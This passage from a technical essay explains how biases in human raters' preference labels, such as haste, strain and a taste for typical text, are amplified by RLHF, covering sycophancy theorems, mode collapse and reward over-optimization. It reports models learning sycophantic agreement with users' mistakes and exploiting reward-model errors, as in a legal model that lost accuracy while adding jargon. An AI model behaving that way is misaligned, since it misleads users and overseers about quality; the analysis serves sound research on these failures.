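Raters can be biased without influencing one another, but if they share working conditions, their errors may also be correlated, which makes the bias harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply a standard formula from survey statistics, $1+(n-1)\rho$, which gives the factor by which correlation reduces the effective sample size, where $n$ is the number of raters in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters who give one label each provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error rises from 1.6 points to about 7, more than twice the three-point shift. The correlation of 0.1 is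 an assumption, since nobody has measured it directly among RLHF raters.

### When the error takes time to find

Haste can cause systematic bias if raters notice surface features at once and find errors only later. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. A polished answer contains an error, and a plain answer is correct. The polish gives the wrong answer an advantage of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the error, once the rater finds it, gives the right answer an advantage of 3. The chance that the rater has found the error after $t$ minutes is $1-e^{-t/10}$. Weighting the advantage of 3 by that chance gives

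$$P(\text{wrong answer wins}) = \sigma\big(1 - 3(1-e^{-t/10})\big)$$

| Minutes | Chance of having found the error | Net advantage of the wrong answer | Wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | +0.71 | 67% |
| 3 | 26% | +0.22 | 56% |
| 5 | 39% | −0.18 | 46% |
| 15 | 78% | −1.33 | 21% |
| 30 | 95% | −1.85 | 14% |

The formula is a simplification, because each rater either has or hasn't found the error. Averaging over these two groups gives 57% at three minutes and 26% at 15. With either method, the majority switches to the right answer between four and five minutes.

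With a three-minute limit, the raters rank the two answers in the wrong order, so a thousand more labels under the same limit would only confirm that order. This can happen even when the raters are careful and have good taste, and all of them prefer the correct answer once they know which one it is.

The drift-diffusion model can represent this with a drift that changes during the choice. *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which one attribute contributes to the drift from the start and another only after a delay. Suppose polish adds 1 per minute in favor of the wrong answer from the start, and correctness adds 3 per minute in favor of the right answer, but only after four minutes. At that point the wrong answer leads by 4 on average. The right answer then gains a net 2 per minute, so it needs two more minutes to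 catch up. A rater who runs out of time just after spotting the error may therefore still be leaning toward the wrong answer.

A lean that exists before the weighing begins can have the same effect. Chen and Krajbich represent it by moving the starting point of the total toward one boundary. If the total starts at $z$ instead of zero, the chance of choosing the better answer becomes

$$P = \frac{1-e^{-2v(a+z)}}{1-e^{-4av}}$$

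With a drift of 0.5 and a starting point half a unit toward the worse answer, a rater chooses the better answer 79% of the time when the boundary is at 2, but only 46% when it is at 1. A rater who expects longer answers to be better might start with such a lean when the worse answer is longer, since length is visible before reading begins. A lower boundary can therefore reverse the preference of a rater who starts with this lean, but not of one who starts out neutral.

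### Experiments on time pressure

The best evidence that early information counts for more under time pressure comes from choices about money. Chen and colleagues offered 126 students a smaller sum sooner or a larger sum later, such as 40 in 7 days or 60 in 30 days. The students chose the larger sum 59% of the time without a time limit, 66% with a two-second limit, and 54% when they had to look at the options for ten seconds before choosing. The researchers used mouse movements to estimate whether each student considered the amount or the delay first. Under the two-second limit, students who considered the amount first, as most did, chose the larger sum more often, while those who considered the delay first chose it less often.

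In four further experiments, Chen and colleagues controlled the order by showing one attribute 1.5 or 3 seconds before the other. In the first, students chose the larger sum 63% of the time when the amount appeared first, 58% when both appeared together and 53% when the delay appeared first. The other three experiments found the same pattern, including two in which students couldn't choose until both attributes were on the screen.

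Teoh and colleagues tested how order and haste act together. They had 200 people online decide how to divide money with a stranger and made them look first at either their own payoff or the stranger's. Under high time pressure, people who saw their own payoff first chose more selfishly. Under low pressure, the estimated effect was a fifth as large and not statistically significant. This fits the two-answer example, in which extra time weakens the first impression.

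Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Chen and Krajbich gave 102 people a series of similar choices and found that a two-second limit made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish. They attribute this to different starting points, meaning that people lean toward one option before they compare the two. Teoh and colleagues found that starting points alone predicted the effects of time pressure poorly in their own data, and that adding where people looked improved the predictions. Both effects could act on a hurried rater, favoring what the rater already expects or notices first.

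People in a hurry also consider fewer attributes. In *Inferences under time pressure* (2008), people under high pressure mostly behaved as if they picked the option that was best on the most important attribute and ignored the other attributes. Under low pressure, a weighted sum of all the attributes predicted their judgments better. This held whether the researchers limited the time for each choice or made slowness costly, as pay per task does for raters.

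Ignoring some information can be sensible when time is short. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, simulated ten decision rules and found that under time limits several simple rules were clearly more accurate than weighing all the information. They suggest that a simple rule is usually further along when time runs out. But it works well only if there is time to examine an attribute that matters. A rater who considers accuracy the most important attribute of an answer may lack the time to check it, and may judge by tone or layout instead.

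The main contrary evidence comes from *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (Olschewski and Rieskamp, 2021), in which 43 people chose between pairs of gambles with either 2 or 30 seconds for each choice. When the researchers estimated risk preference and consistency separately, consistency fell under time pressure and risk preference didn't measurably change. People did choose the riskier gamble more often under the short limit, 40% of the time compared with 36% under the long one, but more random errors alone would raise a rate that starts below 50%.

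A second experiment, with 60 people and time limits averaging about four seconds, gave the same result. It included pairs in which one gamble was worse whatever a person's taste for risk. Under time pressure, people chose the worse gamble more often both when it was the riskier one (9.7% of the time instead of 3.3%) and when it was the safer one (22.5% instead of 16.8%). Label noise would produce this kind of increase in errors in both directions.

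Olschewski and Rieskamp did find some movement toward simple rules. In the first experiment, the estimated chance that a person compared single outcomes instead of weighing everything rose from 4% to 23%. In the second it rose from 21% to 38%, but that increase was statistically uncertain.

Their method matters for studies of raters. If a shorter limit raises the share who choose a flawed answer from 30% to 40%, noise could explain the whole rise, but it couldn't explain a rise from 45% to 55%, because noise alone doesn't push a share past one half. Their gambles differed from text because every outcome and probability was on the screen from the start, so no option had a hidden flaw that took minutes to find.

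Some biases need time to develop. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* reviews an experiment by Pettibone in which people had between two and eight seconds to view three options. An option usually becomes more popular when a similar but worse one appears beside it, but this effect was weaker when people had less time. Longer time limits might therefore strengthen such effects among raters who rank several answers at once, as OpenAI's raters did for InstructGPT.

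Haste does not always make people more impulsive. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes a study by Lindner and Rose in which time pressure weakened people's preference for immediate rewards, apparently because they paid more attention to the size of a payoff than to its timing. In *Tempus fugit*, time pressure had no effect on attitudes to risk when people could only gain, but made them more cautious when they could only lose. Teoh and colleagues first found a small drop in generosity under time pressure, but it did not reappear in two repeat experiments.

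One reason for such mixed averages is that people differ in what they look at first, so their individual shifts can cancel out. Raters of text probably differ less, because everyone sees an answer's length and layout before they can check its facts, and their shifts would then be in the same direction. The experiments on money didn't test this, since none involved reading long answers, and their time limits were close to the time people needed just to take in the numbers. They support the mechanism but give no estimate of its size for a rater with three or 15 minutes.

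### Strain as a source of shared bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk developed their account to explain a possible effect of strain, not haste. They propose that a rater's choices depend on the rater's state at the time, including mood and attention, and that long exposure to distressing work can change that state. Each state $s$ has its own Bradley-Terry scores, and the labels reflect an average over states:

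$$\bar p(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = E_s\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y\mid s) - r(x,y'\mid s)\big)\big]$$

If raters' states shift their choices at random around a stable preference, the effect is label noise. But if many raters spend months in a similar strained state, the reward model learns a blend of strained and unstrained preferences. High agreement between these raters would not reveal the problem, and neither would testing the reward model on more of their labels.

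Their specific guess is that strained raters come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and put off practical advice. They derive five predictions:

- A rater's preference for such answers grows with exposure to distressing content.
- The style is strongest in a model's answers about trauma or loneliness and weakest in answers to neutral questions, whereas general training for warmth would affect all topics about equally.
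- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- On prompts about distress, affected models offer more validation relative to advice and referrals.
- On prompts that are borderline for safety, affected models tend to offer support instead of a formulaic refusal.

The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no data from raters or results from models. In the audit, researchers would give each model 200 prompts, sample at least five answers to each prompt, and measure features such as how early validation appears. Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other predictions concern style, which could also come from deliberate design or other parts of training.

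A proposed pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, to test whether the measurements are reliable. The pilot couldn't show an effect of human strain, because another model, GPT-4o, rated the comparisons used in Tülu's training. Most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, although Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that workers may move between moderation and rating. Sawyer's moderation work at GlobalLogic combined distressing material with haste.

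The formula $p_0+f\delta$ also applies to haste, with $f$ as the share of hurried labels. In the two-answer example, the wrong answer gets the higher score only if more than about 84% of the labels come from raters who had three minutes instead of 15. A smaller share still narrows the right answer's lead, which falls from 1.33 to about 0.48 when half of the labels are hurried.

Developers could test for such a bias more easily than for strain, because they can record how long each label takes. But comparing fast labels with slow ones would be misleading, since the fast ones may be accurate simply because the comparisons were easy. In the drift-diffusion model, people decide fastest when one answer is clearly better. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses this link to learn how strong a preference is. To isolate the effect of haste, a developer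 would have to give raters the same pairs of answers under randomly assigned time limits.

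## How a small tilt in the labels changes what a model writes

Training can turn a shift of two or three percentage points in raters' choices into a much larger change in what a model writes, because the probability of an answer grows exponentially with its reward. The size of this change can be calculated exactly for an ideal version of RLHF, in which the reward model reproduces raters' preferences perfectly and training finds the best possible policy.

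### The distribution that ideal training produces

KL-penalized training looks for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting $1/\beta$ times its KL divergence from the base policy. For a prompt $x$, that policy is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}, \qquad Z_x(\beta) = \sum_{y}\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Ideal training multiplies each answer's base probability by the weight $e^{\beta r}$, and dividing by $Z_x$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result into the training objective. For any policy $\pi$, this gives

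$$E_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z_x(\beta) - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$. The DPO loss uses the same formula.

Suppose three answers have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third has a reward 1 point higher than the other two. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities become 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40. With $\beta=5$, the third answer gets 97% of the probability. The first two keep their ratio of five to three because they have the same reward.

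### When a trait becomes more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view when it is wrong. Their main theorem covers any trait. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes the share of answers with the trait by

$$E_{\pi_\beta}[g] - E_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

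The covariance is positive when the base policy's answers that have the trait tend to have higher weights. To prove the result, we write both shares with the same denominator, $Z_x$. The share after training is $E_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z_x$. The share before training is $E_{\pi_0}[g]$, which equals $E_{\pi_0}[g]\,E_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]/Z_x$ because $Z_x$ is the average weight $E_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]$. The difference between the two numerators is, by definition, the covariance.

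A trait therefore increases exactly when it covaries positively with the weight. This can happen even if raters don't care about the trait itself, as with the word "crucial" in the answers about bridges.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the result reduces to a comparison of two averages. Let $p$ be the share of base answers with the trait, $m_1$ the average weight of those answers and $m_0$ the average weight of the rest. The share changes by $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)/Z_x$, which amounts to multiplying the odds:

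$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

When optimization is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and the trait's frequency changes by approximately $\beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the average reward of answers with the trait minus the average reward of answers without it. The trait then becomes more common if $\Delta$ is positive.

Under stronger optimization, a few answers with very high rewards can affect what a model writes more than the average reward does. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while correcting answers have a reward of 0 apart from a rare few that score much higher. Suppose 1% of the correcting answers score 5, and half of all base answers agree with the user. The share that agrees rises to 60% at $\beta=0.5$ but falls to 3% at $\beta=2$, where the model mostly writes the few high-scoring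 corrections.

### What a 52.4% preference can do

Suppose raters choose an answer with some trait over an equally good answer without it in 52.4% of comparisons. Some experimenters have measured preferences this slight. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this preference implies a reward gap of $\log(0.524/0.476)$, or 0.096. If 10% of the base policy's answers have the trait, their odds are one to nine, and training multiplies those odds by $e^{0.096\beta}$.

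| Optimization strength $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 22.5% |
| 20 | 6.8 | 43% |
| 50 | 122 | 93% |

A $\beta$ of 10 corresponds to a KL coefficient of 0.1, and a $\beta$ of 20 to a coefficient of 0.05. The weak-optimization formula works well at small $\beta$ but gives only 18.6% at $\beta=10$, because it leaves out the compounding.

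The example assumes that the reward model learns the gap exactly and that all else is equal. Answers can still differ in other ways that affect reward, as long as those differences are distributed the same way among answers with and without the trait. If answers with the trait tend to be less accurate, and the labels reflect that, the reward they lose for inaccuracy counteracts the trait's growth.

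According to the formula $p_0+f\delta$, hurried raters could turn an even split into this lean if they supplied 16% of the labels and favored the trait by 15 percentage points more than the other raters did.

Training also magnifies the effect of an error that raters miss when they have little time. In the invented example of a polished wrong answer and a plain correct one, the wrong answer had a net advantage of 0.22 after three minutes of checking and −1.33 after 15. At $\beta=5$, training on the three-minute labels triples the odds that the model writes the wrong answer rather than the correct one, while training on the 15-minute labels divides those odds by more than 700.

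### Traits that the base policy lacks

Ideal training can't create a trait that the base policy never produces, because multiplying a probability of zero by any weight leaves it at zero. The factor $p(1-p)$ reflects this, since it is zero when none or all of the answers have the trait and largest when half of them do. Shapira and colleagues note that if the base policy is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, there is little sycophancy to amplify.

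A language model gives almost every string of words some probability, so few traits are completely absent. But a trait found in one answer in a million would need its odds multiplied by a million to reach half of all answers, which takes a $\beta$ of 144 with a reward gap of 0.096. Such a rare trait may never appear in the samples that the reward model scores, and then no update can favor it directly. Raters therefore have the most influence on habits that the base policy already has, from its pretraining text or from the human-written answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

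### Choosing the best of N answers

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws $N$ answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Let $U_x(y)$ be the share of the base policy's answers whose reward is no higher than that of answer $y$. If no two answers tie, $y$ wins when the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which has a probability of $U_x(y)^{N-1}$. The share of returned answers with a trait therefore differs from the base share by

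$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\,U_x^{\,N-1}\big)$$

With $N=16$, the procedure makes an answer at the 99th percentile of reward about 14 times as likely, and a median answer about 1/2,000 as likely. As in KL-penalized training, a trait becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the highest-reward answers.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so halving every reward doesn't change which answer it returns. A tiny gap in reward can have a large effect if little else separates the answers. If 10% of answers have the favored trait and all answers are otherwise tied, best-of-16 returns one with the trait 81% of the time. Normally, other differences in reward would outweigh a gap of 0.096 in many draws.

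### When a bias in the labels creates a reward gap

In the theorem, the reward gap is given. To find where it comes from, Shapira and colleagues looked at mixed pairs, meaning comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. Comparisons between two agreeing answers say nothing about how agreement fares against correction. The authors define the labeling bias on a prompt as the average log-odds that raters choose agreement:

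$$B(x) = E_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0\mid x)}{P(y_0 \text{ beats } y_1\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one, both drawn from the base policy. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, $B(x)$ equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. A positive $B(x)$ then makes agreement more common, at least under weak optimization.

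Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without making $B(x)$ positive, because rare but lopsided losses count heavily in log-odds. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10%, which repeat the mistake blatantly, each win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all mixed comparisons, but the average reward gap is −0.09.

Very weak optimization would therefore make agreement rarer in this example. But once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.1, agreement grows, because training removes the blatant cases and multiplies the subtle ones. Raters who catch only obvious mistakes could produce this pattern, and the mistakes they miss would become more common as training continues.

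Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which $B(x)$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward model favors correction by 0.07. They also prove that the reward gap is positive whenever

$$B(x) > \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average difference between the real and fitted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all those probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of one percentage point, the bias must exceed 0.11. A 52.4% preference falls just short of that, so even a small misfit removes the guarantee, although the gap may still be positive.

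The paper suggests two reasons why raters might favor agreement. An agreeing answer can feel more supportive, and a rater who shares the user's misconception will think the wrong answer is right. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. This is a conjecture that the paper doesn't test.

### Tests with public reward models

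Shapira and colleagues then checked how often existing reward models favor agreement. In their prompts, the user asks a general-knowledge question and either adds a wrong guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, or challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user's view in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, each trained on human comparisons, scored the answers.

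On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Corrective answers scored higher on most prompts, but the results suggest that human feedback rewards agreement over truth on a sizable minority of questions.

The two instructions may also have produced different styles, with agreeing answers sounding more encouraging or assertive. The experiment didn't control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for a certain tone. The original raters didn't judge these answers, so the experiment doesn't show which labels produced the gap or whether those raters were in a hurry.

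In the second test, they divided the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N to a different model's answers. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This is partly unsurprising, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the gaps were measured on answers written to instruction, and they still predicted how sycophancy changed in answers that another model wrote without such instructions. That model also became more sycophantic after PPO training. The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that would cancel the growth in sycophancy.

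### A preference for typical text

A bias in the labels can also change the whole distribution at once. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that raters favor typical text, meaning text that is familiar, fluent and predictable. They cite psychological research in which people judged easily processed statements more likely to be true, and liked things more after seeing them often. To measure typicality, they used the probability that a base model assigns to the answer, and wrote the reward as

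$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for the trained policy gives

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\; e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}$$

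Among equally useful answers, the second factor is constant, and training raises each base probability to the power $\gamma = 1+\alpha\beta$, which is the same as lowering the sampling temperature to $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma=2$, base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With a large enough $\gamma$, the model almost always gives the most typical answer. This is an extreme form of mode collapse, the loss of variety when a model puts most of its probability on a few answers.

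The effect is strongest where many answers are about equally good, as with jokes or stories, because the choice between them then depends on typicality. More labels wouldn't help because the bias is systematic, a point that *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) repeats.

Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, and the researchers tested whether the more typical one got the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the more typical answer's odds of getting the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47, which raises a 50% chance to about 59%.

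They also examined four more preference datasets with several base models. The preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. They couldn't hold correctness constant in these datasets, and GPT-4 labeled one of them.

The more typical of two equally correct answers in a HelpSteer pair may also be clearer or better organized, in which case part of $\alpha$ reflects good judgment. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare fast and slow raters, so their estimates don't show whether haste strengthens the preference for typical answers. It plausibly could if familiar wording appeals because it is easy to process.

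The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers fitted $\alpha$ to the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. At $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is then about 1.06, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives 6.7. The bias can still matter. If one 100-token answer's log-probability is 0.2 higher per token than another's, typicality alone makes training multiply its odds against the other by about 3.

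### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a model trained this way retains much of its earlier variety, and that a different prompt could bring it out. When asked for a joke about coffee, the model gives its most typical joke. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, the user instead asks for several jokes and the probability of each. The most typical response to that request is a varied list, ideally one that resembles the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

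In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as ordinary prompting on a measure of semantic diversity. More capable models gained more. After preference training, Tülu 3 kept about 67% of its base model's diversity on poems with the method, and about 24% with ordinary prompting.

Much of the gain can come from asking for a list. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, a request for several jokes scored 2.93, and Verbalized Sampling scored 3.01. The probabilities mattered more for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for many answers. For example, when GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 87% of the valid answers with one version of the Verbalized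 Sampling prompt and 93% with the plain request.

The written probabilities can also be wrong. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to draw from distributions described in the prompt, such as the results of a biased coin. Verbalized Sampling reduced the error only from 0.589 to 0.518, where 0 means perfect sampling, because the probabilities the model wrote were as inaccurate as its draws. This fits Zhang and colleagues' own finding that weaker models benefit less.

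The prompt's success doesn't show why the variety was lost. With ordinary prompting, most of Tülu's loss came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference labels were used. Those labels came from GPT-4o, so the Tülu results provide little evidence about human raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce diversity, depending on the model and dataset.

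### Reward over-optimization

The explanation so far assumes that the reward model reproduces raters' preferences exactly. Real reward models make errors of their own, and training favors the answers they overrate. Over-optimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A base policy produces three answers with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others, the closed-form distribution gives these results:

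| $\beta$ | Share of the rare, overrated answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, and quality improves. Later it moves probability to the overrated answer, though a developer who watched only the reward would still see steady progress.

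The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, played the part of the raters. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on them. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold score, which first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

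$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The best-of-N score peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

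Random error alone can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the learned reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward still rises with the learned one, but more slowly. When the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, it rises half as much. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as one that becomes larger or more one-sided among the highest-scoring answers.

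The curve can take other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. For instance, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because its ranking is still correct.

Over-optimization doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods such as DPO. Smaller models, and models held closer to the base policy, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but didn't stop over-optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the decline can begin before training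 finishes its first pass through the data.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) compared a legal reasoning model's answers to 320 test questions before and after training with GRPO. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, all surface features that someone in a hurry might mistake for quality.

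Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of labels. They derived a law and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \;\approx\; c\,\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $c$ is a constant. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the labels contain too little information for further gains, and more optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

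A developer who halves the time per comparison can buy twice as many labels for the same money. Under the law, going from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 11.5 to 12.2 and the gain by about 3%. Aouad and colleagues found that the law also held with random label noise, but they define what is good by their gold model's scores, so they don't consider systematic bias in the labels.

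Gao and colleagues' gold score has the same limit, because it measures how far a reward model departs from its raters but doesn't measure the raters' own errors. Better reward models reduce over-optimization, but more faithfully reproduce any bias the raters share.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimization. Real training has neither and may stop far from the ideal policy. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

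They ran most of their experiments with no explicit penalty, as many developers of reasoning models now do. This corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, for which the closed form puts all probability on the highest-scoring answers. In practice, the outcome depends on the number and size of the training steps. Even with a penalty, a coefficient of 0.1 doesn't guarantee the 22.5% in the example, and a shorter run would produce a smaller change.

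Distance from the base policy is also an imperfect guide. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect reward. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01.

Finally, the closed form treats each prompt separately, but real training changes weights that all prompts share. Those changes can combine patterns the base policy already had into text that it almost never produced. The rule that training can't amplify an absent trait therefore holds strictly only in the ideal case. The formulas predict the direction of a change better than its size, and Shapira and colleagues tested only the direction.

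## Experiments on what raters reward

No published experiment appears to have given people the same pairs of model answers under randomly assigned time limits, although such a test would be affordable. Researchers would need about 400 comparisons under each time limit to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in how often people choose a flawed answer. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 4,400. Both numbers grow if each person judges many pairs, because one person's choices aren't independent of each other.

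Earlier research had found that people change their behavior when they know they are training an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, ran three experiments on how much people deliberate when they make this change. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer, so they had no long text to read or facts to check.

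In experiments with model answers, researchers have instead varied the text, tracked how people read it, or asked people to judge it twice. The results show which rater preferences training could amplify, and some researchers also recorded how quickly people worked.

### A slight preference for overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated why models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They compared the Base version of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which has had no preference training, with the Instruct version, which has had instruction tuning and preference training with DPO. Both models continued the first halves of 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020, when few scientists could have used a chatbot to write them. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's,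 while "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and used all but one of them more often than the scientists had in the real second halves.

Any step in Instruct's training could have caused this difference, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer text with these words. They had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords, and kept versions of 90 to 110 words. They dropped any version with one of 21 notorious words, such as "realm" and "groundbreaking", because some readers already reacted against them. They scored each remaining version by adding up its words' percentage increases from Base to Instruct and dividing the total by 1,000. A single "nuanced" added more than 8 points. Each of the final 30 pairs contained a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract. The high-scoring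 versions averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring versions averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there, from countries where English is an official or widely used language. Nine in ten were from Africa. Each person saw 20 of the pairs and several test items, and for each one chose the version they preferred overall.

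Juzek and Ward then excluded 187 people, or 46.8%. Of these, 158 failed attention checks, 11 completed too few items and 18 repeatedly answered too fast. Juzek and Ward discarded ratings that took less than 40% of the estimated minimum reading time, which is 225 milliseconds plus 25 for each character. For two abstracts with 1,500 characters in total, the minimum is about 38 seconds and the cutoff about 15. A typical reader needs 52 seconds for both abstracts, so a rater could still pass by skimming them or by reading less than a third of the text at a normal pace.

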